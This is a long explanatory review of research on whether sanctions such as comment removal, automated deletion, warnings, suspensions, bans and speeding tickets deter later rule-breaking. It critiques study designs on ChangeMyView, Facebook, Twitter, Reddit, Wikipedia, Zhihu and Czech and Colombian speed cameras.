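Suppose the sanction has no effect, and everyone breaks the rules in 20% of their comments, before and after 3:00. Moderators usually catch half of these violations. But when they remove someone's comment, they also read everything that person has posted since, and catch every violation. A moderator reads Ann's c₋₁ this way at 3:00, so its recorded rate is 20%. She posts c₁ after the moderator has left, so its recorded rate is 10%. Ben posts both of his comments before a moderator reads them at 3:40, so the recorded rate is 20% for each. The estimated effect is (10 − 20) − (20 − 20), or −10 percentage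 points, even though the sanction did nothing. Ann and Ben have identical recorded rates before 3:00, so the built-in check doesn't detect the error.

A moderator reading a discussion would easily come across a person's other comments in it. To find their comments in other discussions, the moderator would have to look through their history, which seems less likely to happen routinely. Srinivasan and colleagues found a fall in both places, which is therefore somewhat reassuring. Moderators may also watch people more closely after sanctioning them. They would then catch more of the later violations, which would hide part of any real improvement.

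Software counted the swear words, so the measure of swearing does not depend on the moderators. The delayed-feedback design found no significant change in it. This is compatible with the result for rule-breaking, because ChangeMyView's moderators also remove jokes and bare links, so people could obey the rules better without swearing less. But the only measure in the study that showed an effect of removal was the one that depended on the moderators' decisions.

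### People who stayed, for one more comment

The design can include only people who post again. Srinivasan and colleagues report that people whose comments moderators had removed left the forum at somewhat higher rates than other members, even after adjusting for how active each person had been. This could bias the comparison because Ann knows a moderator has removed her comment when she decides whether to post again, while Ben posts his second comment before a moderator removes his first. If the most hostile people leave after a removal, the comments from those who remain will be better on average, and the estimate may include some of that change in who is posting.

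Some of those who left may have returned under another name. Reddit users are anonymous and the researchers did not try to link accounts, so they would have counted anyone who switched accounts as having left. Their findings apply to people who kept the same account.

Those people were also unusual before the removal. They had to post again within the window to enter the sample, and Srinivasan and colleagues describe them as relatively active. They broke rules at a much higher rate than people in the time series sample. A finding about prolific, quarrelsome users is arguably of special interest to moderators, since such users cause much of their work, but it may not hold for somebody who posts little and rarely breaks a rule. Requiring another post within the window also favours slow removals, because when a moderator deletes a comment within a minute, the user has hardly any time to write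 another.

All the sanctions were first or second removals, since a third removal could lead to a ban. The researchers also pooled every kind of violation, from personal attacks to empty jokes. Someone who didn't know that jokes were against the rules can easily learn this from a removal, and it would be useful to know whether such people account for most of the effect.

The outcome covers a single comment on each side. The design can show that the next comment was less likely to break the rules, but not whether the effect lasted an afternoon or years.

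Srinivasan and colleagues describe the study as exploratory because they did not fix their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They began with thirteen measures of behaviour and dropped five after reviewers suggested reorganising the hypotheses. Seven of the remaining eight suited the delayed-feedback design, giving fourteen comparisons across the two kinds of discussion. If removal had no effect, about 0.7 of the fourteen would still reach the 0.05 level by chance, on average. The result for rule-breaking reached that level in both kinds of discussion, which chance alone would seldom produce, although the two samples may share some removals.

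According to a footnote in the paper, an early version of the analysis without controls showed an eventual increase in violations. In the published version, violations fell among sanctioned users even before the controls were subtracted, so the missing controls can't fully explain the earlier result. The word "eventual" suggests that the early version followed people for longer. If so, the improvement may have been brief, or violations may rise with time among people who stay active, whether or not moderators act. The published analysis can't distinguish these possibilities.

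### Later research that used the delay

The closest later use of the same logic is *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (Li, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2024), which studied players of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II whom other players had reported for cheating or for offensive chat or names. It compared players whom moderators sanctioned on the day of the report with those sanctioned a week or more later, using the second group's behaviour in the meantime to show what happens without a sanction. Moderators sanctioned everyone in the study within two weeks, so both groups included only players they had found guilty.

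Sanctions reduced later reports per match by an estimated 70% for cheating, 46% for offensive names and 31% for offensive text chat. Sanctioned players also played on fewer days, with cheaters playing on 11% fewer.

Not all of this is deterrence. Every sanction for an offensive name included changing the name, so nobody could report the player for it again. The sanctions for text chat included a restriction on the account, a category that covers muting, and a muted player can't send abusive messages even if they want to.

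The gap of a week or more also makes the assumption about delay harder to defend than on ChangeMyView. Li and colleagues warn that players sanctioned quickly may have committed worse offences. They adjusted for nine measures of how people played, such as accuracy and distance travelled, but not for the severity of the offence. They also mention that some delays may arise because moderators act only after a player has collected a certain number of reports. In that case, a player who behaved well after the first report might never have been sanctioned, and so never have entered the comparison group. The group would then over-represent people who kept offending, which would make prompt sanctions look more effective than they were.

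Li and colleagues also compared the two groups after the sanction and found that reports fell further among players whom moderators had sanctioned within three days. The same concerns about who gets a quick sanction apply here. If speed does matter, the ChangeMyView estimate may understate the effect of faster removals, because the design could measure only removals slow enough for the offender to post again first.

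*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) uses the design's timing with a different control group. It studies Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to misleading posts. For each user whose post received a note, the researchers found another user with a similar post and assigned that user a pseudo-correction after the same delay. They followed both users for four weeks before and after the real or pseudo-correction, and detected no reduction in misleading posts. Matching the delays matters because a note can appear only after somebody has posted, so the period just before it will look busy even if the user's habits haven't changed. Unlike Ben, however, the comparison users were not waiting for a correction of their own, so the study depends more heavily on how well the researchers matched the posts.

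Other recent studies of Reddit have used larger samples but not the delayed-feedback design. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites the ChangeMyView study but compares people's behaviour before and after 11.8 million moderation events, with no group of offenders still awaiting a sanction. *Balancing Acts* (Shan and Qiu) reports that removing a post reduces its author's later violations and increases the upvotes the author receives. According to Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, the data covered about 10,000 users and 40 forums, and the effects were stronger when moderators explained the removal. The finding on violations agrees with both analyses of ChangeMyView. Upvotes also rose in the ChangeMyView time series, but the delayed-feedback analysis did not confirm that removals caused the increase.

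A randomised experiment gives a less encouraging result. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022) quotes the abstract of a study whose author reported hateful posts on Twitter at random. Reporting a post made Twitter more likely to remove it, but did not change how active its writer was or how likely they were to post hate again. Choosing posts at random avoids the problems of delay, anger and matching. But the study compares reported posts with unreported ones, and a report only raised the chance of removal, so any effect on the people whose posts were removed would look smaller than it was. Twitter's writers of hateful posts may also care less about the rules than people who join a forum to argue politely.

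The design cannot work without a delay between the offence and the sanction. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) point out in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* that automated systems act as soon as a user posts something, so offenders have no time to show how they would behave without a sanction.

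## What can be learned when software sanctions a user at once?

Facebook's software scores each comment when somebody posts it and immediately deletes it if the score is high enough. The delayed-feedback design won't work there because no time passes between a violation and the user learning of the sanction (the pre-sanction window).

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used a regression discontinuity to compare the later behavior of people whose comments scored slightly above the software's threshold for deletion with that of people whose comments scored slightly below it. Two such comments can be almost equally threatening, yet the software deletes only the one above the threshold.

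Users slightly above and slightly below the threshold have both just written something unusually bad, and both will probably calm down. Anger and regression to the mean should therefore affect the two groups equally and not bias the comparison. The main assumption is that the groups are alike on average, apart from what the software did to their comments. The analyst doesn't have to assume that an earlier trend would have continued, or that moderators were slow for reasons unrelated to the user.

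### Dividing one jump by another

In the simplest case, software deletes every comment above the threshold and none below it. Facebook is less tidy. Users report some comments that scored below the threshold, which can lead to their removal, and other systems exempt some comments that scored above it. The chance of deletion still jumps at the threshold, but not from 0 to 100%. Statisticians call this a fuzzy regression discontinuity, and they estimate the effect of deletion as follows:

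effect = (Y₊ − Y₋) / (D₊ − D₋)

Y₊ and Y₋ are the average numbers of later violations by authors just above and just below the threshold. D₊ and D₋ are the shares of their comments that Facebook deleted.

Suppose Facebook deletes 70% of comments just above the threshold and 10% of those just below, and that the commenters later average 0.24 violations if they were just above and 0.30 if they were just below. Crossing the threshold changes whether Facebook deletes the comment in only 60% of cases, so the people in those cases must account for the whole difference of 0.06. The estimated effect of a deletion is therefore −0.06 / 0.60, or −0.10 violations per person. This estimate applies only to people whose comments Facebook would delete just above the threshold but leave up just below it.

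Hardly any comments score exactly at the threshold, so the analyst must include some from further away. Widening the band of scores adds comments, which makes the estimate more precise, but it also makes the comments above and below the threshold less alike. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues started with comments scoring within 5 percentage points of a threshold, gave the closest ones the most weight, and used a standard method to choose a width that balances the two kinds of error.

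### Two thresholds on Facebook

The study covers 412 million public comments in English, posted between June and August 2022 by 1.3 million adults in the United States. It examines one classifier, used to enforce Facebook's policy on violence and incitement. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues decided against a randomised experiment because it would have left harmful comments online, and malicious users might have exploited the gaps in enforcement.

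The classifier has two thresholds. If a comment scores above the lower one, Facebook hides it, so only readers who switch from the default view to "all comments" can see it. If it scores above the higher one, Facebook deletes it and warns its author that another violation may lead to restrictions. Authors with one recent prior violation also cannot post for 24 hours.

For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored close to a threshold. Over the following 7, 14, 21 or 28 days, they counted how much the user posted and how many of the user's comments Facebook hid or deleted. They treated the hidden and deleted comments as violations, so their count of violations depends partly on the software that imposed the sanction.

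The comparison would fail if people could aim for a score just under the deletion threshold, but they would need to know the score before posting. The researchers found no pile-up of comments on either side of the threshold. They also repeated the analysis on the days before the comment, when the deletion could not yet have had an effect, and found no significant jumps at the threshold. In the week before, first offenders above the threshold had an estimated 0.013 more violations than those below it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

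### Fewer violations, but also fewer comments

Among first offenders, meaning people with no recent violation, deletion with a warning reduced later violations by 0.117 per person over seven days (95% confidence interval 0.084 to 0.151). People just below the threshold averaged about 0.23 violations, so this was a reduction of roughly half.

They also wrote 4.55 fewer comments than people just below the threshold, who wrote about 13. Someone who posts less has fewer chances to break the rules, so a rough count of violations per comment helps to show whether users behaved better or only posted less.

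| First offenders, seven days | Just below the threshold | With the effect of deletion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations per person | 0.23 | 0.113 | −51% |
| Comments per person | 13 | 8.45 | −35% |
| Violations per 100 comments | 1.77 | 1.34 | −24% |

The fall in violations therefore came more from people commenting less than from fewer violations per comment. The 24% fall in the rate per comment is also uncertain, because even if the effect on comments was exactly 4.55, the confidence interval for violations would allow a fall of anywhere from 2% to 47%. The baselines also describe everyone just below the threshold, whereas the effects apply only to people whose treatment depended on whether they crossed it.

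Which figure matters depends on the purpose. The people who would have read the threats benefit from the whole 51%. Someone who posts less after a warning may have decided to stay out of political arguments, which could itself be a form of deterrence. But they may also have gone to argue on another site, and the data can't show that.

Meta's *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) reports that nearly 80% of users with few strikes do not break the rules again in the next 60 days, and concludes that most people respond well to a warning. Another explanation is that most people may not break the rules often enough to be caught again soon. People just below the deletion threshold, who were much less likely to have received a warning, averaged 0.23 violations in a week, so at least 77% of them had none. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a week is shorter than 60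 days.

### Did the effect last?

The estimates for longer periods are below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Days followed | Violations, first offenders | Comments, first offenders | Violations, repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) | −0.107 (−0.187 to −0.027) |
| 14 | −0.144 (−0.197 to −0.090) | −5.72 (−9.25 to −2.19) | −0.155 (−0.281 to −0.029) |
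| 21 | −0.196 (−0.270 to −0.123) | −3.95 (−9.38 to 1.48) | −0.166 (−0.344 to 0.012) |
| 28 | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) | −1.99 (−10.12 to 6.14) | −0.277 (−0.483 to −0.072) |

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion had a lasting effect on rule-breaking but only a temporary effect on activity. If they are right, this is better evidence of deterrence than the first week's results alone, because people who post as much as before but break fewer rules have changed how they behave.

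The table supports a more modest version of this claim. Each row counts from the day of the comment, so the 28-day total includes the first week. If deletion had kept preventing 0.117 violations every week, that total would have reached about 0.47, but the estimate is 0.19 and its interval extends only to 0.29. Most of the effect on first offenders therefore probably came early, though they do not seem to have made up for it by breaking more rules later.

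The return to normal activity is less certain. The 28-day estimate for comments is small, but its interval includes both ten fewer comments and six more. The rows also cover different numbers of first offenders, from 162,149 at seven days to 60,175 at 28 days, so comparisons between them are rough.

Repeat offenders received a 24-hour suspension on top of the deletion and warning. The follow-up period excluded the suspension, so the estimates don't count a fall in violations that occurred only because users couldn't post. Violations still fell by similar amounts, though the 21-day estimate was not statistically significant. The effect on the number of comments was not significant over any period. With only 29,825 repeat offenders at seven days, the estimates are less precise than for first offenders.

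The suspension may have had an effect even though the results were similar. People who offend again after one sanction may be harder to deter, and a warning alone might have had less effect on them. The study includes no repeat offenders who received a deletion without a suspension, so it can't show how they would have responded.

### Why did hiding comments make no difference?

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author's later violations. Over seven days, first offenders whose comments Facebook hid had an estimated 0.007 more violations, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.026. The estimate is based on 723,278 people and is precise enough to make even a reduction one-tenth the size of deletion's effect unlikely. The results for repeat offenders and for longer periods were also close to zero.

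The simplest explanation is that users get no warning when a comment is hidden, and a sanction can't deter someone who doesn't know about it. But comments are also hidden at a lower score, where they are milder and the people who write them may be different. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding might have more effect at another threshold.

Under the hiding rule, comments just below the deletion threshold are normally hidden, so the study compares deletion and a warning with hiding, not with doing nothing. The researchers note that the full effect of deletion could be larger if hiding has an effect too.

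This comparison is useful for studying deterrence because few people see the comment in either case, so the warning is a more likely reason for the difference than other users' reactions. Those reactions could still contribute, because hidden comments stay visible to some readers. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced later violations by other people, who had received no warning, by 0.876 per thread (interval 0.218 to 1.53). A deleted comment can't provoke an angry reply, which would give its author another reason to write a threat. Some of the improvement among authors may therefore come from quarrels ending early.

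In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) tested whether people on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, write less offensive material when they see less of it. They ran two experiments, each of which randomly assigned 100,000 members to see either a filtered or an unfiltered site. The filter cut views of offensive comments by 12% in the first experiment and views of offensive posts by 95% in the second, but it did not change how much offensive material members wrote in either experiment.

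Grüning and Katsaros present this as an extension of Facebook's null result for hiding, but they randomised the comments' readers rather than their writers, so their experiments can't show how an author reacts to having a post hidden. Offensive comments were also rare. Members in the first experiment averaged about 0.012 each in 30 days, and the researchers could reliably detect only a change of roughly half that average or more.

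### Only at the threshold

The Facebook estimates describe people whose comments scored close to the deletion threshold. Someone who posts an explicit death threat scores far above it, and may be more determined than the borderline offender or more alarmed by a warning. The design can't show which, because nearly everyone who writes such a comment has it deleted, leaving no similar people whose comments stayed up to compare them with.

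The threshold was also part of Facebook's system of penalties, in which a warning raised the penalty for the next violation. People may therefore have responded to the threat of a suspension as well as to the deletion. In 2023, after the study period, Meta announced that it would apply more severe penalties at the seventh strike. The same warning might have a different effect when the next penalty is further away.

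### Speeding tickets and a complete record of behaviour

Facebook's count of violations leaves out whatever its software and users missed. A person who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier no longer caught would appear to have reformed. Ideally, the researcher would have a record of everyone's behaviour that does not depend on whether they had been sanctioned.

Speed cameras provide something close to this. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, studied five monitored roads in Říčany, a town just outside Prague. Cameras record every car's number plate at both ends of a stretch of several hundred metres, and the system calculates the car's average speed, whether or not its owner has ever received a ticket. The data cover 26 million journeys by more than 1.3 million cars between 2014 and 2018.

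The police send a ticket only if the car was at least 14 km/h above the speed limit, and they never published that cutoff. Dušek and Traxler took each car's highest speed during an initial four-month period, then compared how cars just above and just below the cutoff were driven during a later four-month period. The design is fuzzy, as on Facebook, because some cars above the cutoff never got a ticket and some tickets arrived late.

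A ticket reduced the share of journeys above the speed limit by 9.5 percentage points, or about a third, from roughly 30% to 20%. The share fast enough for another ticket fell by 70%, from 0.7% to 0.2%. Drivers used the roads as often as before, so less driving can't explain the fall.

The sanction was also simpler than Facebook's. The usual fine was about $40 and did not increase for repeat offenders. Insurers did not find out about it, and nobody in the study lost a licence. This rules out incapacitation and the threat of a heavier penalty next time as explanations for any change in driving. Dušek and Traxler conclude that the ticket taught drivers that the town enforced its speed limits.

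### What the complete record adds

A complete record can show whether people obeyed the rule or only avoided the sanction. After a ticket, drivers mostly replaced fast journeys with journeys below the speed limit. If they had learned only to avoid another ticket, many would have driven slightly less than 14 km/h above it. Journeys at 7 to 14 km/h above the limit, which never lead to a ticket, fell about as sharply as journeys that do, and a researcher with only the list of tickets would have missed this.

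The record also shows regression to the mean. When Dušek and Traxler followed the same cars over time, the raw share of speeding journeys fell by about 15 percentage points after a ticket arrived. But the weeks before included the journey that triggered the ticket, which was fast by definition. After they excluded that journey and adjusted for traffic, weather and other conditions, the fall was about 10 points. This is close to the 9.5 from the comparison at the cutoff, which relies on different assumptions.

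Tickets usually arrived some weeks after the offence, so these data, unlike Facebook's, cover the period between the offence and the sanction. Excluding the journey that led to the ticket, speeding did not decline in the weeks before the ticket arrived, but it dropped as soon as the ticket came. Drivers apparently did not slow down on their own after an unusually fast journey.

The effect also lasted far longer than the Facebook study could measure. Among 4,291 cars that used the roads regularly, speeding was still below its earlier level two years after the ticket. But the cameras were still there and may have been a constant reminder.

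The response was weaker among the cars that later received a second ticket, about 17.5% of those ticketed. In the first ten weeks after the first ticket, their speeding fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points. The second ticket reduced it by about 7 points. Dušek and Traxler warn that they defined this group by its later behavior, which partly explains its weak response to the first ticket.

Company cars improved less than private cars in the first three to five weeks, by about 2 percentage points, and then largely caught up. The ticket goes to the owner, and a company may take time to find the driver or may pay the fine without telling them. The study could track only cars, not drivers, so the effect on the person who was speeding may be larger than estimated.

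On the whole, receiving a ticket mattered much more than the size of the fine. The fine roughly doubled at 23 km/h above the limit, but drivers just above that point did not slow down significantly more than those just below it. There was some sign that the larger fine had an additional effect when the road ahead was clear and fast driving was easiest.

### Behaviour outside the cameras' view

Speed cameras record every car on the stretches they monitor but nothing elsewhere, so their records could miss drivers who slow down for the cameras and speed up on the next road. In Říčany, a ticket from one camera reduced speeding by about 29% on the same stretch and 32% on the other monitored stretches, so drivers did not slow down only where they were caught. Dušek and Traxler could time cars on just one unmonitored stretch. They found no sign that ticketed drivers sped up there, but few cars made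 that journey and a traffic light made the timings imprecise.

*Behavioral responses to fines* (Ferro, 2026) studies speeding tickets in Bogotá, where the cameras are easy to see but the speed that triggers a ticket is secret. Ticketed drivers were 17.5 percentage points less likely to be caught speeding again within six months, compared with a rate of 22.6% among drivers without a ticket. To find out whether they drove differently away from the cameras, Ferro examined crashes across the whole city and found no significant change.

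Ferro argues that the data would have revealed a large effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to support that. About 3.6% of unticketed vehicles had a crash, and the margin of error is consistent with tickets cutting that figure by as much as three-quarters or raising it by as much as two-thirds. The share of motorcycles also differed by about 9 percentage points between the groups on either side of the threshold. Ferro adjusts for this, but the difference casts some doubt on the assumption that the groups were otherwise alike. The study doesn't show whether drivers changed their habits or only learned where the cameras were.

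### Does it help to sanction people at once?

Instant sanctions are harder to study, but they might also deter people better. In *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, Dušek and Traxler (2024) tested this in Říčany by having the authority's software put tickets in random order. They compared tickets that the town sent within four days of the offence with others that typically took two to four weeks. They also studied an earlier backlog, when some tickets were up to three months late.

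Speeding fell by 34% to 44% after a ticket, with no robust difference between prompt and late tickets. Economists and criminologists whom the researchers surveyed had expected prompt tickets to work better. But people were 7% to 9% less likely to pay on time when a ticket took four weeks or more.

A prompt ticket still prevented more speeding in total, because drivers kept speeding until it arrived. For the same reason, instant sanctions online should prevent more violations than late ones, even if each is no more persuasive. But the experiment compared delays of days with delays of weeks. Facebook deletes a comment within moments, while its author may still be angry and have the argument open on the screen, and drivers' reactions to a ticket that arrives two days later are a poor guide to how people react to such a fast sanction.

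## What happened to users who were warned, suspended or banned on other platforms?

Facebook warned people at the moment it deleted their comments, so the study of its thresholds can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the deletion. Other researchers have followed people on Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu after a warning, an explanation, a suspension or a ban. The evidence is weaker for heavier sanctions because outside researchers can send warnings to randomly chosen users but can't suspend anyone, and after a ban they can no longer follow the person through the account they were watching.

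### A warning from a stranger

*Short of Suspension* (Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment that tested warnings on Twitter. In July 2020 the researchers found 5,754 recently created accounts that had posted words from a dictionary of hateful terms. They expected Twitter to suspend some of these accounts, so they saved their follower lists. Twitter suspended 59 of the accounts over two weeks. From the followers of 27 of them, the researchers selected 4,327 people who had used hateful words in at least 3% of their own tweets. They randomly assigned each person to receive one of six warnings or none.

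The warning was a single public tweet from an account the researchers had created, which had about 100 followers. It told the recipient that Twitter had suspended someone they followed, probably for hateful language, and that they risked being suspended too.

Over the next week, the warnings lowered the share of hateful tweets by 0.7 percentage points from an average of 7%, a relative fall of about 10%. People in the study posted about eight tweets a day, so each person posted roughly 0.4 fewer hateful tweets that week. The effect had disappeared a month later, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021).

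Random assignment accounts for regression to the mean, which affects the control group equally. Software counted slurs listed in a dictionary, so the result doesn't depend on moderators' attention, but anyone who switched to slurs outside the dictionary would appear to have improved. Nobody lost access because of a warning, so loss of access can't explain the fall in slurs.

Yildirim and colleagues describe the intended effect as general deterrence, because the recipients learned that Twitter had sanctioned somebody else. The experiment did not test specific deterrence, which is the effect of a sanction on the person who receives it. The warnings also came from a stranger who had no power to suspend anyone. An official warning might carry more weight, or it might provoke a backlash that the stranger's tweet did not, and the researchers urge Twitter to test this.

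In the other randomised experiment on Twitter, reporting hateful posts led to more removals but did not change what the people who posted them did next. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, the people attacked in the posts became more active, so reporting may help them even if it does not deter those who post hateful content.

### Explaining a removal

Moderators often remove posts without giving a reason. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, used 32 million Reddit posts to study what people do after a moderator removes their post and explains why. According to their abstract, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Transparency in moderation really matters*, explanations reduced the odds of later removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

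This evidence comes from regression models fitted to existing records, so it doesn't establish that explanations reduced later removals. Moderators may explain removals mainly to people who seem to have made an honest mistake, and delete spam without explanation. Forums that explain removals may also have clearer rules. In either case, people who received an explanation would have fewer later removals even if they never read it.

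Zhou and colleagues also compared bots with people, using 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They report higher "compliance" after a message from a bot than after one from a moderator's personal account or from the account that a forum's moderators share. They calculate compliance from two other scores:

- **Self-censorship** depends on x, the logarithm of N_after / (N_before + 1), where the two Ns are the numbers of posts in equal periods after and before the event. The probability of self-censorship is 1 / (1 + e^(1.443(x + 1.846))). It reaches 50% when someone posts about 16% as much as before.
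- **Resistance** depends on r, the number of further moderation actions divided by the sum of those actions and the person's later posts. The probability of resistance reaches 50% when r is 0.5.

Compliance is the probability that neither applies:

P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

Someone who posts as often as before and has one further removal for every four posts gets a compliance score of 93.3%, compared with 93.5% for someone who posts just as often and has no further removals. Posting at the same rate makes x 0, which gives a self-censorship probability of 6.5%. The removals make r 1/5, which gives a resistance probability of only about 0.25% because the resistance curve is so steep. (This uses the slope of 20 in the paper's text, which matches its reported median; the printed formula has a slope of 0.2.)

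The score therefore mostly measures whether people kept posting. The results fit this reading. Bots' advantage over shared moderator accounts was 7.8 percentage points in compliance and 8.5 points in self-censorship, while the median resistance score was practically zero for every kind of moderator. Readers could easily mistake greater compliance with bots for fewer rule violations afterwards.

Bots and people also handled different cases. The table shows the share of each group's explanations that cited a particular reason, calculated from Zhou and colleagues' counts.

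| Reason for moderation | Bots | Shared moderator accounts | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account issues | 55% | 18% | 15% |
| Formatting or structure | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| Breaking a forum's rules or scope | 8% | 29% | 26% |
| Harmful or illegal content | 0.5% | 7% | 4% |

"Account issues" means the account was new, unverified or short of karma, the score Reddit users earn from other people's votes. A newcomer with too little karma has not misbehaved, and will probably stop triggering the bot after using the account for a while. That change has little in common with how someone reacts to a removal for harassment.

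Zhou and colleagues found that bots kept their advantage within each category, and that it was largest for harmful or illegal content. But even within a category, bots remove what a simple rule can detect, and human moderators handle the rest. The researchers state that their observational design cannot establish causation. They also identified removals from removal explanations, so the study has no comparison group of people whose posts moderators removed without explanation or left up.

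### Suspensions on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's moderators can block an editor from contributing for a set time, with the stated aim of deterring repeat offences. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 editors after their first block. They had been blocked for personal attacks, harassment, disruptive editing or edit warring, in which editors repeatedly undo each other's changes. The study excluded spammers, vandals and anyone with less than a month of activity or fewer than eight comments, to focus on real members of the community. The median block lasted one day.

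| What happened after the first suspension | Share of editors |
|---|---|
| Another block within a week | 15.4% |
| Another block within six months | 38.5% |
| Another block at any time in the data | 52.3% |
| Departure during the suspension | 10% |
| Departure within six months | 30% |

Reoffending here means being blocked a second time for any breach of the rules. Departure means the editor stopped commenting on discussion pages, so someone who kept editing articles without discussing them would count as having left.

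The paper's introduction gives a different reoffending rate, 18% within six months, which can't describe the same editors under the same definition. Among editors who were blocked again, the median wait was 32 days, so about 26% of all the editors must have reoffended within that time. The 38.5% figure is the better one to use because it comes from the section that defines the outcome, though later papers have repeated the 18%.

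Neither figure shows whether suspensions deter reoffending, because the study doesn't estimate how often these editors would have reoffended without being suspended. Previously blocked editors were much more likely to be blocked than editors with a clean record at the same stage of membership, but that could be a selection effect.

The rate is harder to interpret because editors who left couldn't be blocked again. If none of the 30% who left had reoffended first, 55% of those who stayed did. Some probably had reoffended before leaving, so the true figure is likely lower. The rate also depends on what moderators notice, as it did on ChangeMyView, and Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledge that some people reoffend without being blocked.

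More active Wikipedia editors were less likely to leave during a suspension but more likely to reoffend. Someone who writes more has more chances to break a rule, so the researchers compared each reoffender with a reformed editor who had performed at least as many actions after the suspension. The link between activity and reoffending remained. These editors may care so much about Wikipedia and their disputes that they stay and continue those disputes.

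Within a month, 30% of editors suspended for more than a day had left, compared with 24% of those suspended for a day or less. The two groups did not differ significantly in reoffending, but longer suspensions could still have a deterrent effect. Moderators choose the length and presumably give longer suspensions for worse conduct, so the effect could be to bring the worse offenders down to the same rate as the milder ones.

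### People who posted more after a suspension

Zhihu suspends users for one day to two weeks. *Social Media Moderations, User Ban, and Content Generation* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) followed 34,258 active users from September 2020 to January 2021, of whom 7,376 were suspended at least once. It compared each person's activity before and after a first suspension, using fixed effects for users and weeks. After returning, people posted about 13% more answers than they otherwise would have.

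The researchers explain this apparent defiance with reactance, a psychological theory that people who lose a freedom try to reassert it. But they counted answers, most of which presumably broke no rule. The users in the data averaged 0.63 answers a week, so a 13% rise is about one extra answer every three months. Purdue University's *Badges, Bans and Building Better Behavior* (2026) describes the increase as 12.7 more answers in six weeks. This is probably a mistake for 12.7%, since the average user wrote fewer than four answers in that time.

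The size of the increase is also uncertain, with the paper's estimates ranging from about 2% to about 30% depending on the statistical model. Activity may already have been rising, because these users posted significantly less five weeks before the suspension than one week before it. If people are more likely to be suspended when they are becoming more active, the comparison would count some of that growth as an effect of the suspension. The increase was no longer statistically significant by the seventh week.

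After a suspension, users' answers on Zhihu were about 26 words shorter on average, more subjective and more negative. Users with an "Excellent User" badge or answers that Zhihu had highlighted did not show the same increase in posting. Purdue University reports that these users posted less after a suspension and that their answers became better and more appropriate. Suspensions may therefore affect users differently depending on their standing on the site. The effects also faded with repeated suspensions.

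Zhang and colleagues conclude that suspensions are unsuitable for malicious behaviour, because people suspended for advertising or unfriendly conduct became much more active than others. The evidence for this is poor, because only a small portion of the data was labelled with those reasons, and the estimate, taken literally, implies a difference of several thousandfold.

### Bans and new accounts

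A banned account shows no further activity, so researchers can see what its owner does next only by finding them somewhere else. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, used Wikipedia's records of people whom moderators had caught running several accounts. They found 8,551 people who had opened a new account after a ban, and compared each person's old and new accounts.

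Half of the new accounts appeared within about four days and 20 hours of the ban, though some people waited a year or more. Many people returned to the same subjects. On average, the old and new accounts had 12% of their edited pages in common, compared with 0.01% for pairs of unrelated malicious accounts. The new accounts lasted a median of three and a half days before being banned, compared with 18 days for the old ones, but made more edits per day.

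The ban briefly interrupted these people, who then returned to Wikipedia under other accounts. Their share of all banned users is unknown because the sample includes only people whom Wikipedia's moderators caught and banned a second time. It leaves out people who never came back, people who came back and behaved, and people who came back unnoticed. The last group could be large. Reddit's moderators identify only 10% of evaders, according to official Reddit statistics cited by Niverthi and colleagues.

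Because the data include only second accounts that moderators caught, they leave out the most successful evaders and make new accounts look shorter-lived than they are. Even so, 32% of the new accounts lasted longer than the old ones. Their owners chose usernames less similar to their old ones and swore slightly less than before, yet they returned to the same pages even more than evaders who were caught sooner. They appear to have become better at avoiding attention while pursuing the same aims.

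Evaders behaved differently from other banned users even before their first ban. Their accounts had been active for a median of 18 days and had made 15 edits, compared with four hours and three edits for banned accounts with no known successor. The evaders had also sworn less and edited more pages. Someone with a long-running interest in a subject has more reason to return than someone who vandalises one article for fun. Niverthi and colleagues trained a model on such differences. Given one future evader and one other banned account, it would rank the evader as more likely to return about 78% of the time.

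Studies of banned communities are more common, but they measure the effect of closing a forum rather than sanctioning an individual user. When Reddit closes a subreddit (one of its forums), the members typically keep their accounts. Thomas, Riehm and colleagues (2021) found in *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* that about 4% to 10% of active members left Reddit after most such closures. Those who stayed had lost a meeting place and its audience, but had not necessarily broken a rule themselves. Cerulli, Cima and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Big Ban Theory* that researchers also can't compare behavior in the forum before and after the ban, because the forum no longer exists. They have to study what its members do elsewhere, where different rules and different people may explain any change.

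### Fear of punishment or a sense of fairness?

In classical deterrence theory, people offend less when they expect punishment to be likely and severe. In a rival account, people follow rules when they regard the authority behind them as legitimate, and may defy a punishment that seems unjust. A moderator who relies on fear would lengthen suspensions, while one who relies on fairness would put the effort into explaining decisions and handling appeals.

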